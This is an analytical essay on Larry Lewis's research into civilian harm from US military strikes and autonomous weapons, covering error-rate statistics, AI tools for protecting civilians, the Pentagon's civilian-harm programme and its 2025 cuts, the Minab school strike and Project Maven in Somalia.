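A simple calculation, which is not from Lewis, illustrates how much data the comparison would need. If a weapon goes through 300 independent trials without a mistaken attack, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent, because a weapon with that rate would pass all 300 trials about 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call that 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

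Comparing two weapons takes many more uses. Suppose that an existing weapon causes 1 incident per 1,000 uses and an autonomous one causes 1 per 2,000. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of uses needed for each weapon is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

An 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level requires about 47,000 uses of each weapon. Those uses would produce about 47 incidents with the existing weapon and 24 with the autonomous one. The coalition carried out fewer than 47,000 airstrikes against the Islamic State up to the end of 2018, counting all weapons. More frequent errors take fewer uses to compare, with only about 430 of each weapon needed to tell a rate of 10 percent from one of 5 percent.

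The calculation also assumes that each use is independent and that the error rate stays constant, but both assumptions may fail in war. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (2021), a research summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, pointed out that risk analysis usually treats the probability of an unwanted event as constant, which does not match naval operations. Copies of the same software share the same flaws, so one unfamiliar situation could cause many mistakes at once. After a major software update, much of the earlier evidence might no longer apply.

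Testing before fielding can reveal common failures, but it can rarely show that a rare failure is rare enough to be acceptable. Once a system is fielded, a military can start looking for causes after the first few incidents, but it might wait years for a reliable comparison of error rates. Lewis's cross-incident studies are therefore more useful for rare errors than his proposed rate comparison.

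Lewis expected such studies to reveal dangers of AI that nobody had foreseen, just as earlier ones had exposed the problem of misidentification. In the Navy plan, he recommended starting the cycle before fielding, with regular experiments and a detailed assessment of each one. The Navy could sometimes experiment without the finished technology, much as the US Marine Corps had set up a helicopter squadron and begun developing its tactics before it had any helicopters. CNA's summary of the revised plan distinguished risks tied to particular missions, which experiments could reduce, from technical risks such as bias, which would require help from industry and academia.

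### The self-driving car analogy

Lewis used self-driving cars to argue that a machine can obey the rules and still be dangerous. He cited a 2015 study by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan and reported that self-driving cars were five times as likely as conventional ones to be in a crash. The self-driving cars had not been at fault in any of the crashes, but they failed to anticipate other drivers' mistakes. In 2017 a self-driving shuttle on its first day in service stopped correctly behind another vehicle, which then reversed into it. Lewis wanted autonomous weapons to practise the equivalent of defensive driving, by complying with the law of armed conflict and also taking extra steps to avoid mistakes, such as checking again for civilians before an attack.

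The crash figure was weak evidence even then, because the cars in the study had driven only about 1.2 million miles and had 11 crashes. Schoettle and Sivak cautioned that they could not rule out a lower crash rate for self-driving cars than for conventional ones.

The figure is also out of date. In 2025 researchers employed by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, published a study of 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human at the wheel. They found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than they would expect from human drivers on comparable roads. The result applies only to Waymo's cars in the cities where they operate.

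Lewis's point about following rules does not depend on the old figure. But the later data show that measuring rare harm takes a lot of experience, even on public roads, where investigators can usually reach a crash. In war, a military may never learn who died in a building it bombed, and its enemy is trying to deceive its weapons.

### Who bears the cost of learning

Learning after fielding raises a moral objection, because the mistakes the military learns from may harm civilians. Lewis came closest to addressing it in his August 2018 paper, where he discussed the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. They accept that societies tolerate some risk from medicines and bridges. But autonomous weapons mainly benefit the military that uses them, by saving money and protecting its soldiers. Simpson and Müller think it would be unethical to gain those benefits by putting civilians in greater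 danger.

Lewis concluded from this that a machine should pose less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. He rejected the philosopher Robert Sparrow's demand for perfection because human soldiers do not meet it either. Under Lewis's standard, a military could field a machine if it already knew that the machine's error rate was low enough. For rare errors, though, it may have to field the machine to find out, and Lewis did not resolve this circularity.

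His other proposals would reduce the harm from early mistakes, for instance by starting where there are few civilians. The Navy plan also listed nine ways to make autonomous weapons safer. For example, a system guarding a port could warn or disable an approaching ship before using lethal force, and a system that loses communications could return to a set location. An unmanned craft could also move closer to check a suspected threat, because it has no crew to protect. These measures are sensible, but a military that wants to use an autonomous weapon among civilians must eventually try it there.

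The objection also raises the question of who is accountable for a mistake. Some critics argue that autonomous weapons can leave no one responsible. Lewis replied that the chain of command would remain responsible, as it is for any other weapon, and that the decision-maker would answer for a fault he or she could have anticipated. Yet Lewis also expected AI to fail in ways nobody had anticipated. There might therefore be no individual to hold responsible for the first civilian deaths from such a failure, although the institution could still acknowledge the harm, make amends and correct the fault.

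### Matching AI tools to causes of harm

By 2022 Lewis had turned to how AI could protect civilians. He and Andrew Ilachinski, also of CNA, began with the causes of past incidents, drawing on CNA's studies from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. They divided the cases into misidentification and collateral damage, then subdivided each group by what had gone wrong.

Misidentification can begin when a force misreads people's appearance or behaviour, or when it attaches correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or vehicle. Collateral damage can occur when planners overlook civilians, when civilians arrive later, when a weapon misses, or when a strike causes secondary explosions. Most of the collateral damage that Lewis and Ilachinski examined was unexpected.

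They then looked for causes specific enough for existing AI techniques to address and suggested four starting points.

| What goes wrong | Proposed AI tool |
|---|---|
| Civilians enter the target area shortly before an attack | Software that watches the surrounding area and alerts the crew |
| Conditions change after planners estimate the danger to civilians | A comparison of old and new images that flags changes, such as extra vehicles near a building |
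| Surveillance loses the real target and follows a civilian vehicle | An alert that the vehicle is no longer the same one |
| A crew overlooks the emblem on a hospital or aid site | Software that recognises protective symbols, such as the red cross |

Australia's armed forces had already tried the last idea in field experiments. Lewis and Ilachinski thought other tasks, such as devising a different way to carry out an operation, were too open-ended for the AI of the time. They also stressed that no tool could eliminate the risk.

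In a broader survey, Lewis and Ilachinski compared 26 actions that can protect civilians with 33 classes of AI application. Every action matched at least two applications, and the average was about seven. They decided the matches themselves, so the survey lists ideas worth investigating but cannot show that any of them works.

They also gave no error rates for the four tools. Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if the danger it detects is uncommon. Suppose that unseen civilians are present in 10 of 1,000 attacks. Software that detects nine of those cases but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other attacks would produce nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. A false alarm may do little harm when there is time to look again, but crews who see too many may start ignoring alarms. They would therefore need training in when to trust the tools, as Lewis recommended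 for weapons.

### The Kabul strike as a test case

Lewis and Ilachinski applied their approach to the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which the military was still investigating when they wrote. They identified two apparent causes, the misidentification of the driver and the arrival of civilians near the car. An alert might have prompted the crew to look again, and software might have paused the attack automatically. A tool that recorded normal civilian activity and the locations of aid organisations might have shown that the driver's stop at an aid office had an innocent explanation.

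Lewis and Ilachinski knew what had gone wrong before they chose the tools, and they did not run any software on the strike's video or intelligence. Their test shows that the tools address plausible causes of the strike, but not that they would have prevented it. Because the children were apparently outside the drone's field of view when it fired, software analyzing only that video could not have detected them then. The aid office would also have had to be in the database, and people already convinced they were following a terrorist would have had to take the alert seriously.

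A single known disaster also cannot show how often a tool would miss civilians in other attacks, or how often it would interrupt an attack needlessly. A stronger test would run the software on archived video from many attacks, including those that harmed nobody, and hide the outcomes from the people judging the alerts. This would put no civilians at risk, but the military would need to have kept the video and to know who was there.

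## The Pentagon's programme and the war with Iran, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, a year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon published an action plan for preventing civilian harm and learning from it. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had ordered it after the strike and a New York Times series on deaths from US airstrikes. The resulting programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR), turned much of what Lewis had recommended into permanent jobs and procedures.

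The programme's hub was the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023 under Michael McNerney, who had led RAND's critical work on civilian casualties. Other staff worked inside the military commands. Civilian environment teams would tell planners where civilians were and which buildings and services they relied on, while assessment cells would examine reports of harm. The programme also had a database of civilian harm records. Investigators in Afghanistan had looked mainly for culpability, but a December 2023 instruction listed finding causes and learning from them among the purposes of an incident assessment.

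ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about 200 people worked on the programme. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force targeting specialist who advised it, described something close to a learning loop at Joint Special Operations Command. He said Admiral Frank Bradley, then its commander, ordered reviews of past strikes that had harmed civilians and used the findings to mandate changes. Bryant's account does not show whether harm then fell. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, found that the military remained slow to compensate victims and that outsiders struggled to monitor some of the new policies.

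### Preparing for a large war

The Pentagon asked CNA how the programme could work in a war against a power of comparable strength. In *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) drew on CNA's analysis of more than 2,000 incidents from the previous two decades. They found that several safeguards usually failed together in an incident, and that the failures fell into four types.

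| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Breakdown in communication and command | An aircrew and a soldier on the ground talked about two different buildings without realising it |
| Poor understanding of the civilian environment | A headquarters had a hospital on its no-strike list, but the aircrew could not see the list |
| Cognitive bias and false assumptions | A commander assumed that nobody innocent would be on a mountain, and soldiers killed five girls collecting hay |
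| Failure to explore ways to reduce harm | Pilots could divert a laser-guided bomb to an empty spot if civilians appeared, but the military never sought the same option for GPS-guided bombs |

The two examples at the top of the table come from the same attack. In October 2015 a US gunship went to help Afghan forces in Kunduz. Its intended target was a prison under siege by the Taliban, but the coordinates it received led to an open field. The crew found a T-shaped building 400 metres away that matched the description from the ground, and received clearance to fire. The building was a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and the attack killed 42 people. The organisation had sent the military the hospital's location three days earlier.

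Lewis and colleagues recommended giving forces information about civilians before a mission, in case the enemy jams their communications. They wanted new technical standards that would let aircraft data links carry the locations of civilian sites. They also proposed that reviewers look for false assumptions in war plans and that exercises test new tactics. They expected the work to take a decade or more. They warned that the civilian environment teams, as the action plan described them, risked repeating old mistakes because they had no streamlined way to get their information to everyone who needed it.

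Many officers feared that such measures would hamper them in combat. According to ProPublica, critics of the programme argued that the law and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who needed to act quickly. Lewis and colleagues replied that the approach was not the same as restraint, again citing the special operations forces in Afghanistan whose success rate rose as their rate of civilian harm fell. They conceded that commanders must sometimes choose between protecting civilians and achieving an objective.

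That evidence rebuts the claim that protecting civilians always makes forces less effective, but it is less reassuring about a large war. Both rates in Afghanistan could have improved because the forces gained experience or better intelligence. A crew watching a suspect from an aircraft the enemy cannot reach also loses little by waiting, whereas a unit under artillery fire may lose its chance to shoot back if it waits.

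Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that their incidents came from counterinsurgency and counterterrorism, so they compared these with friendly-fire incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq and from exercises that simulated intense combat. One incident, in April 2003, closely resembled Kunduz. A US soldier told an F-14 pilot that enemy forces were at a T-intersection. It was a crossroads, but the soldier could see only three of its arms. The pilot found a T-intersection elsewhere and bombed US special forces and their Kurdish allies there. The Americans had been transmitting their position electronically, but nobody had passed it to the data link that the aircraft used.

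Such cases are good evidence that the same kinds of failure occur in larger wars, but weaker evidence of how often each kind would occur. Jammed communications could make confusion more common, and commanders would more often foresee civilian deaths and accept them, which was rare in CNA's data. The finding that misidentification causes about half of civilian harm may therefore not apply to larger wars. Iraq in 2003 was also a far weaker opponent than the powers the Pentagon had in mind.

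A large war would also make the method harder to use. Lewis and colleagues thought it would be impractical to assess every incident, so they recommended estimating harm across whole operations, using satellite images and population data. These estimates could show where and in what kinds of operation civilians were dying. But Lewis's most useful findings, such as where artillery crews aimed their first rounds, came from details in individual files. Lewis and colleagues would still assess prominent incidents in detail, but those may not be typical. Investigating a random sample would give a more representative picture of causes.

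### Cutting the programme

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made "lethality" a priority. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2025) described an order to cut 8 percent from defence programmes outside 17 protected areas, which put the action plan at risk. Current and former personnel told ProPublica that the programme was collapsing by late February. They estimated a year later that about 90 percent of it had gone.

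An unreleased Pentagon report gives firmer figures for the centre. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Two defence officials told Turse that the number was unchanged in July 2026. Before the cuts, the centre had given basic training to 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies, the State Department and elsewhere. The centre also scrapped its records database and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

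Such an assistant could be useful if it helps a small staff read reports faster, but faster assessments will not replace a shared database for comparing incidents. Its errors could also enter the record, especially if nine people have little time to check its work.

Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme. General Dan Caine, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had written during his confirmation that commanders saw "positive impacts" from it. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a hearing in summer 2025 that he was committed to making its ideas "part of our culture". By ProPublica's account, most commands had at most one adviser left to carry on the work, which in principle could be done without a large central office.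 Central Command had cut its team from ten to one, then refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war with Iran.

The Pentagon cannot formally close the centre without approval from Congress. Rose and Allam reported in August 2026 that criticism might lead to a partial restoration of the programme, but it is unclear whether any of it had been restored by early December. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters in September.

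Lewis still leads CNA's work on civilian harm. In November 2025 he joined a panel on protecting civilians in urban warfare. Lawfare released it as a podcast, *Lessons for Civilian Harm Mitigation in Urban Warfare, from Gaza and Beyond* (2026). He does not appear to have commented publicly on the Minab school strike, which happened three months after the panel.

### The official count for 2025

In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025. The two deadliest attacks, both in Yemen, killed more than 140 of the 153, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Airwars had documented the Yemen campaign strike by strike.

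If more than 140 people died in two attacks, the official total leaves at most 12 civilian deaths for all other US operations that year combined. Yet the United States carried out at least 125 strikes in Somalia alone during the first year of Trump's second term, according to New America figures cited by ProPublica. One of them, in September 2025, killed a man whom the military described as a weapons dealer. Villagers said he was Omar Abdullahi, a clan elder who mediated disputes. If they are right, the military misidentified him and could easily have recorded him as a fighter.

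Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn (2026) argued in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military had failed to account for dozens of victims. Hunke works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns on civilian harm. CBS News noted in *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) that the Pentagon's total also omits everyone killed in US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, at least some of which the administration had described as drug-smuggling vessels. Excluding those deaths reflects a judgement about who counts as a civilian, which better surveillance would not settle.

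The Pentagon accepted responsibility for two of its deadliest attacks in years, so the cuts had not stopped it from acknowledging harm. But it is hard to tell from the count whether harm outside Yemen is rising or falling.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. ProPublica reported that, according to Iranian health officials, the strike killed more than 165 people, most of them under 12, and wounded nearly 100. Turse gave a toll of more than 150.

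Trump blamed Iran for the strike, while Hegseth said it was under investigation. The evidence points strongly to the United States. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. Of the countries fighting, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks. By July, Turse was calling the strike a US attack.

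The school stood a few yards from a base of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it. Maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013. One plausible explanation is that US target data still listed the building as military, which would make the attack a misidentification. If the missile was meant for the base and missed, the deaths were collateral damage, and newer target data alone would not have prevented them.

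Lewis and colleagues' four types of failure help to organise what is known about the strike, although they do not make this comparison themselves. The closest match is poor understanding of the civilian environment, because anyone preparing the strike could have found the building's use from public information. False assumptions may also have contributed if planners relied on an old classification without rechecking it. If an analyst had recorded the building's change of use in a system that did not feed the target list, then communication also broke down, much as it did at Kunduz.

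There is less evidence on unexplored alternatives. A school next to a base is a fixed site, so planners who knew about it could have considered other aim points, weapons or times of day, but it is unclear whether they did. Former personnel told ProPublica that under the old programme, staff would have started mapping civilian sites and updating the no-strike list months before the war, and that they believed this could have made a difference. Their view is reasonable, since the school was easy to identify, but it comes from people who lost their jobs or saw their work dismantled. The programme also had not yet solved the problem of getting such information to the people who choose and attack targets.

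AI's part in the strike is unclear too. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to combine surveillance feeds and other data and speed up targeting. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI could produce targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Speed would make an outdated record more dangerous if it left less time to check, but a person working slowly from the same record could have made the same mistake. Software that compares old and new images, as Lewis and Ilachinski proposed in 2022, might have helped by flagging that the building had changed.

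Even a thorough investigation of Minab would not establish whether the same failure occurred elsewhere in the campaign, a question that matters for Lewis's method. Answering it would take a study of incidents across the war. Lewis and colleagues warned that lessons from a single incident had sometimes led commanders in Afghanistan to make changes that increased the danger to civilians. Officials told Turse that the centre's remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

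### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a rare attempt to compare civilian harm before and after the introduction of military AI. It uses Airwars' own records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before the military introduced Maven there, in December 2017, with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version published by The Intercept. The last row is calculated from those three.

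| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the rise in deaths per strike accounts for roughly 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of harmful strikes also rose, from about 9 of 64 before Maven to a little over 30 of 153 after it, but this could also be chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that large would still appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

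Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Around the same time, lower-ranking commanders gained authority to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the danger to civilians, even without AI.

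The larger number of strikes may, however, be partly an effect of Maven, which aimed to find more targets and attack them faster. If so, dividing deaths by strikes would hide the harm caused by the extra strikes. Shabibi concluded that there was no evidence that Maven had reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm either.

Like Lewis's work, the study compares rates as well as totals and examines whether a change in practice altered the outcome. But it lacks the information that made his Afghan studies useful. Airwars did not know which strikes had used Maven, because that is classified, and it could not read the military's files to learn why each harmful strike went wrong. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same period and under the same rules, then examine the causes of the harmful ones.

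The military may not have the records for such a test. Central Command first told Airwars there was no indication that AI had been used in a strike that killed a civilian named Abdul-Rahman. It later said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US incident assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target. A study across incidents based on those assessments could not identify failures caused by AI.

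Somalia is also becoming harder to study from outside. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

Senators have begun trying to regulate how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, found that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. A modest reporting rule would fill the gap that the Somalia study exposed. For each strike, the military would record whether AI helped find or check the target, which version of the software it used and what people did to verify the result. Incident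 assessments would have to include that record.
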